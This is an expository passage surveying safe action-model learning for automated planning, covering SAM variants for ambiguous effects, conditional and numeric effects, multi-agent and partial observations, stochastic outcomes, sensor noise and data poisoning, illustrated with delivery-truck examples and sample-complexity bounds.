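E-SAM, the extended version of SAM learning by Juba and colleagues, handles recordings that leave an action's effect ambiguous. If Ann sends a file to herself and her log then has an entry, the recording doesn't show whether she got the entry as sender or as recipient. E-SAM represents this ambiguity as a logical clause, which states that sending a file creates an entry for the sender, the recipient, or both.

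Ordinary planners can't read such a clause, so E-SAM replaces the uncertain action with substitute actions whose results are certain. Suppose a further recording shows Ann sending herself a file when her log already has an entry, so the learner knows that an empty log isn't a precondition. Sending a file then becomes two actions:

| Substitute action | Where the model permits it | Predicted change |
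|---|---|---|
| Send a file to oneself | sender and recipient are the same person | this person's log has an entry |
| Send a file to somebody | both people's logs already have an entry | none |

If Bob's log is empty, he can send a file to himself but not to Carl. After the planner finds a plan, the program replaces each substitute action in it with the original.

Each open question doubles the number of substitutes, because a substitute either merges the roles concerned or requires the uncertain effects to hold already. Ten questions therefore produce 1,024 substitutes, and twenty produce more than a million. A single question leaves more possibilities open when it concerns a fact about two objects. If Ann sends herself a file and the fact "Ann shares a folder with Ann" becomes true, each place in that fact could belong to the sender or the recipient, so there are four possible effects.

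Learning remains fast, since its running time grows only polynomially with the number of literals and recorded transitions. The exponential growth comes from translating the learned clauses for an ordinary planner. Juba and colleagues suggest avoiding it by passing them instead to a *conformant* planner, which looks for a single plan that works under every remaining possibility.

It isn't clear how many open questions a realistic domain would produce. For their experiments, Juba and colleagues chose only domains where different placeholders always stand for different objects. SAM and E-SAM behave identically in those domains, so the experiments didn't test the substitute actions. These actions are proven to be safe, but there isn't much evidence yet that they are practical.

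### Effects that depend on circumstances

The standard example in *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) is a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction only in patients with a rare blood type. Such a *conditional effect* consists of a condition (the rare blood type) and a result (the reaction).

The basic algorithm can fail here much as it did with the bridge that could hold either package but not both. Suppose the reaction occurs only in patients who have the rare blood type and take aspirin. The records include one patient with the rare type who takes no aspirin and another with a common type who does, and neither reacts to the medicine. The algorithm therefore rules out both "common blood type" and "no aspirin" as preconditions, so its model allows the medicine to be given to a patient with the rare type who takes aspirin.

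Conditional-SAM avoids this by listing every condition that might trigger each result, up to a fixed size $n$. The size is the number of literals in the condition, so "rare type and aspirin" has size two. The list also contains "always", for effects without a condition. The learner then shortens it in two ways:

- If the result is false after the action, the learner deletes every condition that held before the action, since any of them would have produced the result.
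- If the result has changed from false to true, the learner deletes every condition that did not hold before the action.

Suppose $n$ is one, and only blood type and fever could matter. Three recorded patients are enough to find the condition:

| Patient | Reaction? | Conditions still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Rare type, fever | yes | always; rare type; fever |
| Common type, no fever | no | rare type; fever |
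| Common type, fever | no | rare type |

The first two patients don't show whether the blood type or the fever caused the reaction. The learner can still predict that a patient with both will react and a patient with neither won't, so its model permits the medicine in these cases. It forbids the medicine for a patient with only one of the two until the third patient resolves the question. If the recordings had never shown a reaction, the model would permit the medicine only for patients with none of the remaining conditions, or for patients who already had the reaction, since triggering it would change nothing.

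A person has to choose $n$, and a value that is too small makes the model unsafe. With $n$ at one, the learner's list of possible conditions would leave out "rare type and aspirin", and it would make the same mistake as the basic algorithm. A value that is too large is safe, but the list grows quickly. With 20 facts, there are 41 possible conditions of size at most one, 801 of size at most two and 9,921 of size at most three. Without any limit there are about 3.5 billion, and the learner needs a list for every action and every possible result.

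The amount of data grows in a similar way. If $|F|$ is the number of facts and $|A|$ the number of actions, Mordoch and colleagues prove that it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln 3\,|F||A| + 2\ln 2\,|F||A|\left(\frac{2e|F|}{n}\right)^{n} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

recordings, where $e$ is about 2.718. With the truck's seven facts and 12 grounded actions, and with ε and δ at 5%, this gives about 90,500 recordings for $n = 1$ and about 845,000 for $n = 2$. These numbers are upper limits for the worst case, and a better proof could probably reduce them. But no safe learner can avoid the exponential growth in $n$.

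Mordoch and colleagues show this with an artificial domain in which every job starts with a different combination of $n$ "flags" raised, and one fact has to stay false. As far as the learner can tell, the action needed for a job might make that fact true under exactly that job's combination of flags, so the learner has to forbid the action until a recording rules this out. With 20 flags, there are 190 combinations of two but 15,504 combinations of five, and the recordings have to cover most of them.

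The method also assumes that each result of an action has only one condition. If the medicine caused a reaction in patients who have the rare blood type *or* haven't slept enough, a reaction in a tired patient with a common type would make the learner wrongly delete "rare type" from the list. Mordoch and colleagues describe a version that allows "or", but they left it out of their program because its lists become so long.

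They tested Conditional-SAM on six benchmark domains. Some of these contain *universal* effects, which apply to all objects of a kind. For example, when a lift stops, every passenger who wants that floor gets out. In five domains they used 100 problems, and in Nurikabe, the sixth, only the 52 that their planners could solve with the true model. They divided the problems into five parts, tested each part with a model learned from the others, and gave the planners 60 seconds per problem:

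| Domain | Largest condition | Problems solved | Main reason for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 1 | 100% | |
| Maintenance | 1 | 100% | |
| Miconic (lifts) | 2 | 100% | |
| Citycar | 1 | 25% | planner ran out of time |
| Briefcase | 1 | 16% | planner ran out of memory or other resources |
| Nurikabe | 3 | 0% | not established |

(For Briefcase, the running text gives 19% instead of the table's 16%.) The failures in Citycar and Briefcase come from the learned models' preconditions, which were too complicated for the planners to handle. The models were nearly equivalent to the true ones and permitted at least 99% of the valid uses of actions. In Citycar, the success rate fell as the learner received more recordings. After a single recording, the model didn't include the action of destroying a road, which has universal effects. Once the learner had added it, the planner ran out of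 time more often.

### Fuel, load and other quantities

A learner can fully determine a precondition on true-or-false facts by checking a finite list, but a quantity such as fuel can take infinitely many values. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* describes N-SAM, which solves this problem geometrically. N-SAM assumes that numerical preconditions are linear inequalities, all of which must hold, and that each quantity after an action is a weighted sum of the quantities before it, plus a constant.

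Suppose the recordings show a truck making the same drive three times:

| Fuel before (litres) | Load (tonnes) | Fuel after (litres) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 40 | 0 | 35 |
| 40 | 8 | 31 |

On a chart with fuel on one axis and load on the other, the three drives form the corners of a triangle. N-SAM permits the drive everywhere inside this triangle, including the edges. For larger numbers of points, it uses their *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. Here the learned preconditions are

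$$\text{load} \ge 0, \qquad \text{fuel} \le 40, \qquad \text{load} \le \tfrac{4}{15}(\text{fuel} - 10)$$

This is safe because the true region is bounded by linear inequalities, so it has no dents either. If the drive works at two points, it also works everywhere on the straight line between them. The true region therefore contains the whole triangle, whatever its exact boundaries are.

To learn the effect, N-SAM solves three equations with three unknowns and finds

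$$\text{fuel after} = \text{fuel before} - 5 - 0.5 \times \text{load}$$

The learner can now predict that a truck with 30 litres of fuel and four tonnes of cargo will arrive with 23 litres. But it forbids the drive with 20 litres and four tonnes, which lies outside the triangle, although the learned equation predicts that the truck would arrive with 13 litres. It also forbids driving with 50 litres and no cargo, because the recordings don't rule out a weight limit that a full tank would exceed, even though any driver would find this restriction absurd.

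With two quantities, N-SAM needs three points that don't lie on a line. In general, it needs one more recording than there are quantities, and the points must not all lie in a flat slice of the space. Otherwise it bars the action. The improved version, N-SAM\*, can use an action after a single recording. Given only the two drives without a load, it permits driving with no load and between 10 and 40 litres of fuel. Those drives don't show how much fuel a load uses, but this doesn't matter as long as the truck is empty. The paper proves that no safe learner can permit more than N-SAM\* from the same recordings.

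Even this optimal learner has no general guarantee of approximate completeness. The paper derives from older results in learning theory that no safe learner can reliably learn a single inequality between two quantities, such as $x \le y$. For example, suppose all recorded combinations of fuel and load lie on a circle, and every new job is another point on the same circle. The convex hull of the recorded points never contains the new one. A straight line can always separate the new point from the recorded ones, and this line might be the true limit, so the learner has to refuse every new job, however many recordings it has.

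The problem goes away if each limit concerns only one quantity, such as "at least five litres" or "at most eight tonnes". The learner can then permit any combination of values that lie between the smallest and largest recorded for each quantity, and it needs only a moderate number of recordings. An engineer who knows that fuel and load don't interact could greatly reduce the data needed by specifying this.

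The paper compares N-SAM and N-SAM\* with PlanMiner, a program that learns numerical models without a safety guarantee, on ten domains. Each domain had 80 training problems and 20 test problems, and the results are averages over five such splits. N-SAM and N-SAM\* never produced a plan that could not be carried out. For PlanMiner, the share of such plans was 100% in Sailing, 75% in Farmland, 36% in Rovers and 31% in Counters. It was at most 4% in the other domains except Minecraft, where PlanMiner could not learn a model.

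PlanMiner nevertheless solved more problems than the safe learners in several domains, including Depots and Rovers. Its simpler preconditions rule out fewer actions, which often helps when the recordings cover only a small region. In Minecraft, even after 60 recordings, the safe models permitted only 3% of valid uses of actions.

In Zenotravel, a domain about air travel, one of PlanMiner's mistakes was to learn that refuelling adds the tank's capacity to the fuel already in it. Refuelling actually sets the fuel level to that capacity. Under the learned rule, an aircraft with 30 litres in a 100-litre tank would have 130 litres after refuelling. The rule is correct only when the tank is empty. In the same domain, N-SAM\* solved 75% of the test problems after a few recordings, when N-SAM could not yet solve any.

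The computation required rises steeply with the number of quantities, because convex hulls become very complicated in many dimensions. The software used in the experiments handles at most eight. N-SAM can also learn curved limits by treating products such as fuel × load as additional quantities, but this greatly increases their number, from nine to 54 in Zenotravel. In the experiments on the two domains with such products, the learner therefore received a list of the relevant terms, but not their coefficients.

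### When rounding breaks the guarantee

The safety proof for N-SAM also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. If each prediction of the fuel level is off by up to 0.001 litres, the error can reach 0.1 litres after 100 actions. The planner may then produce a plan that leaves the truck slightly short of fuel for its last drive.

*Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* restores the guarantee by requiring every recorded state to be at least $\ell \cdot \epsilon$ away from the action's true limit, where $\epsilon$ is the most error each action can add and $\ell$ is the most steps a plan can have. In the example, every recorded drive must have started with a margin of at least 0.1 litres. The learner can't check this without the true limit, so somebody has to know that the recorded drivers left a reserve. Even then, the guarantee doesn't cover goals that depend on a quantity,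 such as arriving with exactly 20 litres.

In the experiments, both the planners and the program that checked the plans ignored numerical differences of up to 0.1. The result that no safe plan failed therefore holds only within this tolerance. In Zenotravel, calculating with eight decimal places instead of four made no noticeable difference to the share of problems solved. For a delivery truck, a small fuel reserve would cover the error, but for an action with a narrow margin, an engineer needs to calculate the error.

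### Several agents acting at once

Suppose one worker in a depot scans a package while another closes the door, and afterwards the alarm is on. The recording doesn't show whether the scan, the closing of the door, or both switched it on. A similar problem arises if the workers act one after the other but the camera takes a picture only before and after both actions.

A learner can deal with such recordings in two simple ways. It can ignore every moment at which more than one agent acts, which wastes data, or it can treat every combination of actions as a separate action. The second way is safe without any assumption about how the agents affect each other, but the learner learns nothing about combinations it hasn't seen. Ten agents who can each do one of five things, or nothing, have about 60 million combinations ($6^{10}$).

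*Safe Learning of Multi-Agent Action Models from Concurrent Joint Action Observations* (Mordoch, Karat and colleagues, May 2026) assumes that agents acting at the same time do not obstruct each other or change each other's results. Preconditions then cause no extra difficulty. Since every action in the recorded combination worked, the state before it satisfied all their preconditions.

The MA-SAM algorithm assigns effects to agents by logical inference. For example, one recording might show the alarm coming on after one worker scans a package while another closes the door. If another recording shows a worker scanning a package and the alarm is off afterwards, scanning doesn't switch the alarm on, so closing the door must have done it. The learner doesn't need a recording in which closing the door is the only action.

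But if the workers always scan and close the door at the same moment, more recordings of the same kind will never show which action switches the alarm on. Mordoch and colleagues prove that the number of recordings MA-SAM needs can become unbounded in cases like this. Their second algorithm, MA-SAM+, adds *macro-actions*, which represent several agents acting together. Its model can include "scan and close the door" as a single action that switches the alarm on, without specifying which half is responsible. A planner can then have the workers do both when the alarm must be on.

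Both algorithms are safe under the assumption about interference. MA-SAM runs in polynomial time, whereas the running time of MA-SAM+ grows exponentially with the number of agents. Mordoch and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of recordings that any safe learner needs in the worst case. The bound is exponential in the number of agents but only polynomial in the number of facts and actions. For a single agent, the theorem shows that the original SAM algorithm already needs as few recordings as a safe learner can.

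Mordoch and colleagues compared both algorithms with a version of SAM that ignores simultaneous actions. They used benchmarks from a competition for multi-agent planners and a new domain based on *Overcooked*, a video game about cooks sharing a kitchen. They found that their algorithms did at least as well as that version on every measure, with the largest advantage where agents often acted together. MA-SAM+ was far better than MA-SAM in some domains and about as good in many others.

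The assumption about interference is a serious restriction outside such benchmarks. Two trucks that can each cross a bridge safely may make it collapse if they cross together. If the recordings show only single crossings, MA-SAM does not rule out a joint one, because it assumes that neither truck affects the other. Treating each combination of actions as a separate action would avoid this mistake but require far more data.

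### Facts missing from the recordings

The recordings so far have shown every state in full, but in a real depot a box may block the camera's view of the truck's warning lights. *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability* (Le, Juba and Stern, 2024) introduces two algorithms, PI-SAM and EPI-SAM, for recordings with such gaps. Both assume that the recorded facts are correct, even though some are missing.

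PI-SAM uses a literal from a recorded transition only if the recording shows its value both before and after the action. A value seen only before the action can disprove a precondition, but deleting the precondition on that evidence would be dangerous. Suppose the lights are off before the truck unloads, and nobody can see them afterwards. This shows that the truck can unload with the lights off. But if the learner therefore deleted "the lights are on" from the preconditions, its model would permit unloading with the lights off and predict that they stay off, even though unloading may have switched them on.

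| Lights before | Lights after | What PI-SAM learns about "the lights are on" |
|---|---|---|
| off | on | not a precondition; an effect |
| off | off | not a precondition |
| off | hidden | nothing |
| hidden | on or off | nothing |

With this rule, the earlier safety proof still works, because any transition that removes a precondition would also have revealed the corresponding effect.

The amount of data needed depends on how often facts are hidden. If every fact is visible half the time, independently before and after the action, the learner can learn about a given fact from only a quarter of the recorded uses. If it is visible a tenth of the time, this falls to one in a hundred. The problem is worse when visibility depends on whether the fact is true. For example, a camera in a dark yard might detect the lights only when they are on. The learner would then never see them off, and would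 forever keep the unnecessary precondition that they be on.

EPI-SAM also uses the incomplete evidence. From the recording with the hidden lights, it infers that the truck can unload with its lights off, and that the lights may or may not be on afterwards. It passes this uncertainty to the planner, which has to find a plan that works in either case. If the goal is an unloaded truck with its lights off, the plan could be to unload and then switch the lights off, provided that switching them off also works when they are already off. PI-SAM would not allow the truck to unload in this case.

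EPI-SAM guarantees only that every action will work and that the agent will reach the goal. A safe action model predicts the exact state after every permitted action, whereas EPI-SAM's planner may be unable to determine the state halfway through the plan. For the nanobots, EPI-SAM's guarantee is enough. EPI-SAM needs fewer recordings but more computing time, because finding a plan that covers all possibilities is generally much harder than ordinary planning.

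### Where do the symbols come from?

All these learners are told in advance which facts exist. Even PI-SAM is told that the truck has warning lights and when they can't be seen. A camera recording contains only pixels, so something has to turn them into statements such as "the truck is at A".

Some programs also learn this step. Mordoch and colleagues mention LatPlan (2018) and ROSAME-I (2024), which both learn action models from sequences of pictures. LatPlan trains a neural network to turn each picture into a row of true-or-false values, whose meanings nobody specifies, and then learns how actions change them. ROSAME-I starts from facts that a person has named and learns to recognise them in the pictures while learning the action model.

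Neither program offers a safety guarantee, according to *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models*. In their 2026 overview of the field, Mordoch and colleagues credit the SAM family with such guarantees, but none of the members they list starts from images. A neural network could name the facts in each image and pass them to SAM, but the proof would then apply to the network's output, which may not match the real depot where the truck drives. If the network misreads a single picture, the learner can delete a true precondition.

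Even with perfect recognition, the learned model can permit actions that fail if the vocabulary lacks a relevant fact. Suppose trucks with full and empty tanks look the same, and the vocabulary has no fact for fuel. All the recorded trucks had fuel, since all the recorded drives succeeded, but the learner cannot include fuel as a precondition. Its model therefore also permits driving with an empty tank. PI-SAM would treat fuel as hidden and forbid the drive, but only if the vocabulary included a fact for fuel.

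Recordings that contain little besides action names have a more extreme version of the same gap. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information About Actions* (2026) belongs, like LOCM, to a line of research that infers the hidden facts from the order of events. These inferences can work very well in tidy domains, but they are only probable, so they cannot guarantee that an action will succeed. If every fact in the recordings were hidden, PI-SAM could never delete a precondition, and its model would permit no actions.

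A learner that permits some actions must rely on an assumption that goes beyond the recordings, such as that simple explanations are more likely or that the recordings contain every possible kind of sequence. An engineer can supply a better basis by naming the facts that matter, such as fuel, and fitting sensors to measure them. This is much less work than writing the whole action model, but the recordings can't be used to check the engineer's choice of facts.

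## Random outcomes and unreliable recordings

Even when the right facts have been named, a learner can guarantee success only with some probability if an action doesn't always have the same result or if the recordings contain errors. A gripper may drop a package now and then, so even somebody who knew the true action model couldn't promise a delivery. If a sensor sometimes reports the truck at A when it is at B, the learner can't be sure that its model is right, even though its plan may be sound.

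### Almost as good as the drivers

Suppose the gripper slips on one in ten loading attempts and leaves the package where it was. A fixed plan that tries to load the package only once will fail at least one time in ten. A policy can check the result and try again, so planners for random effects usually search for policies.

Random effects also invalidate one of the learner's inferences. When every action has a single certain result, a literal that is false after the action cannot be one of its effects. With the slipping gripper, "the package is on the truck" is sometimes false after loading, although it is an effect. Juba and Stern (2022), in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, conclude that strict safety is unattainable here. They prove two weaker guarantees for an algorithm called SAM+:

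1. The agent can carry out every action that the model permits. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model's limits on how likely each effect is are also correct.
2. If the demonstrators reach their goals with probability $p$, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the learned model yields policies that reach the goals of new jobs with probability at least $p - \varepsilon$.

ε used to limit only how often the planner found no plan, but now it also covers failures during execution. If the drivers complete 95% of their deliveries and ε is 5%, the guarantee allows one failed delivery in ten.

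The probability $p$ is also an average over jobs. If there are ten equally common kinds of delivery, drivers who always succeed on nine and always fail on the tenth have the same $p$ as drivers who succeed 90% of the time on every kind. For a particular job, the planner's calculation is more useful because it gives a lower limit on that job's chance of success. A cautious company could refuse every job for which this limit is below 99%, but some jobs would again have no plan.

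### An interval for every effect

SAM+ learns preconditions as before. For the effects, it counts the recorded uses in which a literal was false beforehand, $n$, and those among them in which it was true afterwards, $k$. The interval for the probability that the action makes the literal true is then

$$\frac{k}{n} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{2n}} \quad \text{if } 0<k<n, \qquad \Big[1-\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{n},\,1\Big] \quad \text{if } k=n, \qquad \Big[0,\,\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{n}\Big] \quad \text{if } k=0$$

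The intervals for $k=n$ and $k=0$ are narrower because an unbroken run is strong evidence. If an effect failed with probability $x$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ uses would be at most $e^{-xn}$, which equals $\delta'$ when $x = \ln(1/\delta')/n$.

All the intervals have to be correct at once, so SAM+ divides the permitted δ among them. The truck domain has seven facts and 12 grounded actions, which makes 168 intervals, counting each fact and its negation. With δ at 5%, $\delta'$ is about 0.03%:

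| Recorded loadings | Package on the truck afterwards | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 75% to 100% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 85% to 95% |
| 200 | 200 | 96% to 100% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 99.6% to 100% |

(As printed, Juba and Stern's condition for the $k=n$ case refers to recordings in which the literal was already true. Their proof needs those in which it was false, and the table follows the proof.)

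The planner then searches for the policy with the best chance of success if every probability takes the worst value in its interval. It would choose a gripper with 1,800 successes in 2,000 attempts over one with 186 in 200. The second gripper has a higher observed success rate, 93% against 90%, but the lower limit of its interval is 78%, compared with 85% for the first.

Most planners for random effects take a single probability, so Juba and Stern also describe a version that uses each interval's midpoint and forbids an action wherever an interval is too wide. The calculated chance of success can then exceed the true chance by a factor of up to $1+\varepsilon$, and the second guarantee weakens to $p - 3\varepsilon$.

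Pasula et al. (2007), in *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains*, had already learned compact rules for random effects and tested the rules in a simulated world of blocks with realistic physics. According to Juba and Stern, that line of work lacked theoretical guarantees.

### Two brakes on one hydraulic line

SAM+ assumes that an action's effects on different facts occur independently. Without any such restriction, the model would need a separate probability for every possible result of every action in every state. For the truck domain, this would mean $12 \times 128 \times 127$, or 195,072, probabilities instead of 168 intervals.

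The assumption can be dangerously wrong. Suppose a truck has a main brake and a reserve brake, and both depend on the same hydraulic line, which loses pressure in 1% of attempts to brake. Each brake engages 99% of the time, so a model with independent effects multiplies the two probabilities:

| After braking | Real frequency | Model with independent effects |
|---|---|---|
| Both brakes engaged | 99% | 98.01% |
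| Only the main brake engaged | 0% | 0.99% |
| Only the reserve brake engaged | 0% | 0.99% |
| Neither engaged | 1% | 0.01% |

If one brake is enough to stop the truck, the model predicts one runaway truck in 10,000 attempts, but the true rate is one in 100. The intervals don't correct this error, because each already contains the correct 99% success rate for its own brake, and more recordings only make them narrower.

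Even ordinary loading violates the assumption that an action's effects are independent. The gripper either moves the package from the ground to the truck or slips and leaves it on the ground. If the gripper works 90% of the time, a model that treats leaving the ground and arriving on the truck as independent gives a 9% chance that the package is in both places and a 9% chance that it is in neither.

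A user can at least find such links in the recordings by counting how often two effects occur together. Juba and Stern suggest treating a small group of linked facts as one variable with several values, so the two brakes would become one variable with four values.

In *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning*, Deng and Juba (2026) drop the independence assumption and instead assume that each action has only a few possible sets of effects, though each set may change any number of facts. Braking has two, "both brakes engage" and "nothing happens", with probabilities of 99% and 1%. This assumption fits many of the standard test domains. The learner still has to work out the sets, which is difficult because when a fact is already true, a recording doesn't show whether the action would have made it true. Deng and Juba prove that their algorithm needs only polynomial time and data as long as the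 number of sets stays below a fixed limit. The learned model permits an action only in states where it describes the outcomes accurately, and they also prove a form of approximate completeness.

Neither assumption includes the other. If a truck tips out ten parcels and each breaks or survives independently, there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible sets of effects. This is easy for SAM+ but hard for an algorithm that relies on there being few sets. In 2022, Juba and Stern left open whether a learner could combine the two ideas by allowing several small groups of linked effects, with each group independent of the others. They also left open how to learn changes that the agent doesn't cause, such as a package sliding off by itself.

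### Small errors in long plans

Suppose each step of a delivery round has a 99% chance of success, but the model estimates the chance at 99.5%. The difference hardly matters for a single step, but over 100 steps that must all succeed, the model predicts a 61% chance of success when the true chance is 37%.

In Juba and Stern's proof, the loss from this source is roughly

$$L \cdot |F| \cdot w$$

where $L$ is the average number of steps, $|F|$ the number of facts and $w$ the width of the widest interval that the policy relies on. The number of facts matters because any of them might change unexpectedly at any step. To keep the loss below five percentage points over 100 steps with seven facts, $w$ must be about 0.00007. An effect that has never failed needs about 114,000 recorded uses for an interval this narrow. An effect that sometimes fails needs about 3.5 billion, since its interval shrinks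 only with the square root of the number of uses.

The complete bound on the number of recordings is

$$m \ge \frac{4096\,|A|^2\,|F|^3\,L^2}{(1-\varepsilon)^4\,\varepsilon^4}\,\ln\frac{4|F||A|}{\delta}$$

For the truck domain, with four steps per delivery and ε and δ at 5%, this gives about 5.6 quadrillion. The proof makes generous allowances at every stage, so the number is a poor estimate of what a real user needs, and the paper reports no experiments that would give a better one.

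An engineer can avoid most of this difficulty by making actions more reliable before anyone records them. If the gripper has a sensor and retries until it holds the package, "load" will almost always succeed. Short plans also help because they have fewer actions that can fail.

### One false reading

The other problem is faulty data. A wrong fact in a recording does much more damage than a missing fact, which PI-SAM can handle. Juba and colleagues' basic learner deletes a precondition as soon as one recording shows the action carried out without it, and never restores it.

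Suppose the lifted learner has correct recordings of several loadings. In one more recording, a sensor wrongly reports that the truck was not at B just before it loaded a package there. After the loading, the sensor works again and reports the truck at B. The learner draws two conclusions:

- "The truck is at the location" was false before a successful loading, so it isn't a precondition.
- The same literal was false before and true afterwards, so it is an effect.

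In the learned model, a truck can load a package from anywhere, and loading moves the truck to the package's location. If the truck is at A, the package is at B and the destination is C, the planner can skip the drive to B. This shortens the plan from four steps to three, so a planner that looks for short plans will choose it, and the real truck will fail at the first step, when it tries to load the package from A.

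More recordings make this worse. If a sensor misreads each fact with probability 0.1%, and loading has two true preconditions, the chance that the learner loses at least one of them is $1 - 0.999^{2n}$ after $n$ recorded loadings. This is 18% after 100 loadings and 86% after 1,000.

### Which errors can a learner tolerate?

The learner can guard against sensor errors by requiring several false readings before it deletes a precondition. Suppose the user knows that a sensor is wrong at most 1% of the time and that its errors are independent. In 1,000 recorded loadings, a true precondition will appear false at most about ten times on average. If the learner deletes a precondition only after 30 such readings, the chance of losing a particular true one is below one in a million. The learner will also keep some unnecessary preconditions that are false in fewer than about 2% of loadings, but these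 should block few jobs.

The guarantee is still only probabilistic, because sensors could in principle go wrong 30 times. Juba and colleagues make the same point about any extension of SAM learning to noisy data. They believe such an extension is possible if errors are independent and either all facts have the same error rate or the user knows the rate for each fact, but they don't work it out.

Their confidence comes from older results about learning lists of conditions joined by "and", the form preconditions take. Goldman and Sloane (1992), in *Can PAC Learning Algorithms Tolerate Random Attribute Noise?*, proved that a learner can cope with any error rate below one half if the rate is the same for every fact, even if that rate is unknown. Bshouty, Jackson and Tamon (2001), in *Uniform-Distribution Attribute Noise Learnability*, describe a later result by Decatur and Gennaro that when rates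 differ between facts, it is enough to know the rates or an upper limit on them.

If all sensors share the same error rate, a learner does not need to know it in advance, because it can infer the rate from the recordings. Suppose every sensor is wrong 10% of the time. All true preconditions then appear false in about 10% of the recorded uses, while a literal that is actually false in 20% of them appears false in 26%. The true preconditions are therefore the group that appears false least often.

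With different and unknown rates, this no longer works. Suppose the recordings show a green signal before 80% of bridge crossings and a red one before the other 20%. There are at least two explanations:

| | Trucks can cross only on green | Trucks can cross on any signal |
|---|---|---|
| Signal before the recorded crossings | always green | green in 80% |
| Signal sensor | wrong in 20% of readings | always right |
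| If the learner deletes "the signal is green" | some crossings fail | correct |
| If the learner keeps it | correct | no crossing on red |

Both explanations produce the same recordings, so collecting more of them won't show which is correct. A safe learner has to keep the precondition. But if trucks can cross on any signal, and waiting for green isn't possible, keeping it leaves 20% of the jobs without a plan, which is too many if ε is 5%. No learner can be both safe and approximately complete here. Goldman and Sloane proved a general limit of this kind. As Bshouty and colleagues state it, no learner can tolerate rates above 2ε if the rates are unknown and differ between facts.

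The learner would have another clue if only the agent's actions could change the world and crossing didn't affect the signal. A signal that was really red before the crossing would still be red afterwards, whereas a false reading would usually be followed by a correct one. This clue disappears if the signal can also change at random. That is presumably why Juba and colleagues say safe learning seems impossible when the world is random *and* the error rates are unknown and unequal. They base this judgment on Goldman and Sloane's example and do not prove it for action models.

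Bshouty and colleagues mention an even simpler case, in which the learner doesn't know whether a sensor is always right or always wrong. Suppose the warning lights appear to be on before every recorded unloading. Either unloading requires the lights to be on, or it requires them to be off and the sensor is wired backwards. If the same truck keeps using the same sensor, the mistake does no harm, because the truck waits for the reading that always accompanied success. It causes a failure when somebody repairs the sensor or installs the model in a truck with correct wiring.

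### Poisoned recordings

Goldman and Sloane call random errors with unequal rates "nearly as harmful as malicious noise". Malicious errors are a realistic concern for anyone who uses recordings from outside sources. In a *poisoning attack*, an attacker alters part of the training data so that the system behaves badly.

The basic safe learner has no resistance to falsified recordings. An attacker can remove every precondition of "load" by adding one invented loading in which every literal before the action is the opposite of that in a genuine recording. The attacker can also relabel a single drive as a loading, which leads the learner to conclude that loading is possible in the state before that drive.

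A counting rule would restore the guarantee if the user knows that the attacker has tampered with at most $r$ trajectories and the others are correct. The learner deletes a precondition only if it was false before the action in at least $2r+1$ trajectories, and adds an effect only if at least $r+1$ trajectories show the change. The proof takes three steps:

1. A true precondition can appear false only in the trajectories that the attacker changed. There are at most $r$ of these, so the learner keeps the precondition.
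2. Every effect in the model is real, because at least one genuine trajectory shows it.
3. If the learner misses a real effect, at most $r$ genuine trajectories show the change, so the literal was false beforehand in at most $r$ genuine trajectories. Adding the attacker's $r$ gives at most $2r$, so the learner has kept this literal as a precondition. The missing effect then makes no difference, as in the original safety proof.

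This guarantee doesn't depend on probability, and it covers any kind of tampering within the limit. But to withstand ten altered trajectories, the learner needs 21 recordings, instead of one, to remove each unnecessary precondition.

Recent research on poisoning has concentrated on offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from recorded behaviour and rewards. *Reward-Free Action Poisoning in Offline RL via Conditional Shapley Value Estimation* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that calculates how much each recorded action contributes to what the program learns, then changes those that contribute most. The attacker doesn't need to know the rewards. The paper proves that the attack can push the learned policy's performance below a chosen level.

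*Certified* defences against such attacks come with a mathematical limit on the damage. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) presents two kinds of certificate for an attack of size $r$. One gives a lower limit on the policy's expected total reward, and the other concerns the policy's choice of action in a particular state. The method uses differential privacy, which adds randomness to a calculation so that no single record can influence the result much. It works in both random and deterministic environments.

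For a system that must avoid failed actions, the certificate for single actions is more relevant, because a policy with a high average reward can still cause a rare disaster. But both certificates compare the policy with the one the same program would have learned from clean data. If the program would have learned to send loaded trucks across a weak bridge even from clean recordings, a certificate only shows that the attacker couldn't change this. The counting rule for action models gives a stronger guarantee, since it protects a model that was already safe.

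Every certificate also depends on a limit on the size of the attack, and somebody has to justify that limit. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, consider it infeasible to guarantee the quality of data when developers train on large amounts of public material. A delivery company that records its own trucks can justify a limit much more easily, because it can control who has access to a few hundred files.

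### A gripper that wears out

Accurate recordings can still mislead the learner if the equipment has changed since they were made. Suppose the gripper succeeded in all 2,000 recorded loadings, but its pads have since worn down and it now slips 5% of the time. SAM+ still gives it a success rate of at least 99.6%. For a round of 20 loadings with no second attempts, the planner calculates at least a 92% chance that all succeed, but the true chance is 36%. The interval doesn't account for the wear because it covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of recorded loadings.

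The worn gripper fails in a state that looks exactly like the recorded ones, so this problem differs from meeting an unfamiliar state. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (2024) addresses agents that enter states outside their recordings, for example after a real-world disturbance. Its method, SCAS, keeps the agent almost entirely within familiar states. A safe action model also handles unfamiliar states sensibly, by permitting fewer actions.

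New recordings don't correct the basic learner either. After a bridge has weakened, drivers may cross it only with empty trucks, but the old recordings of loaded crossings have already removed the precondition "the truck is empty". Somebody has to notice the change, discard the affected recordings and learn the model again.

A safe learner can offer some protection if an engineer includes the equipment's condition among the facts. Suppose each state contains the fact "the gripper has made fewer than 10,000 lifts", and this was true throughout the recordings. The learner can't rule this fact out as a precondition of loading, so it keeps the fact. Once the gripper has made 10,000 lifts, the model stops permitting it to load, even though no recording shows a worn gripper failing.

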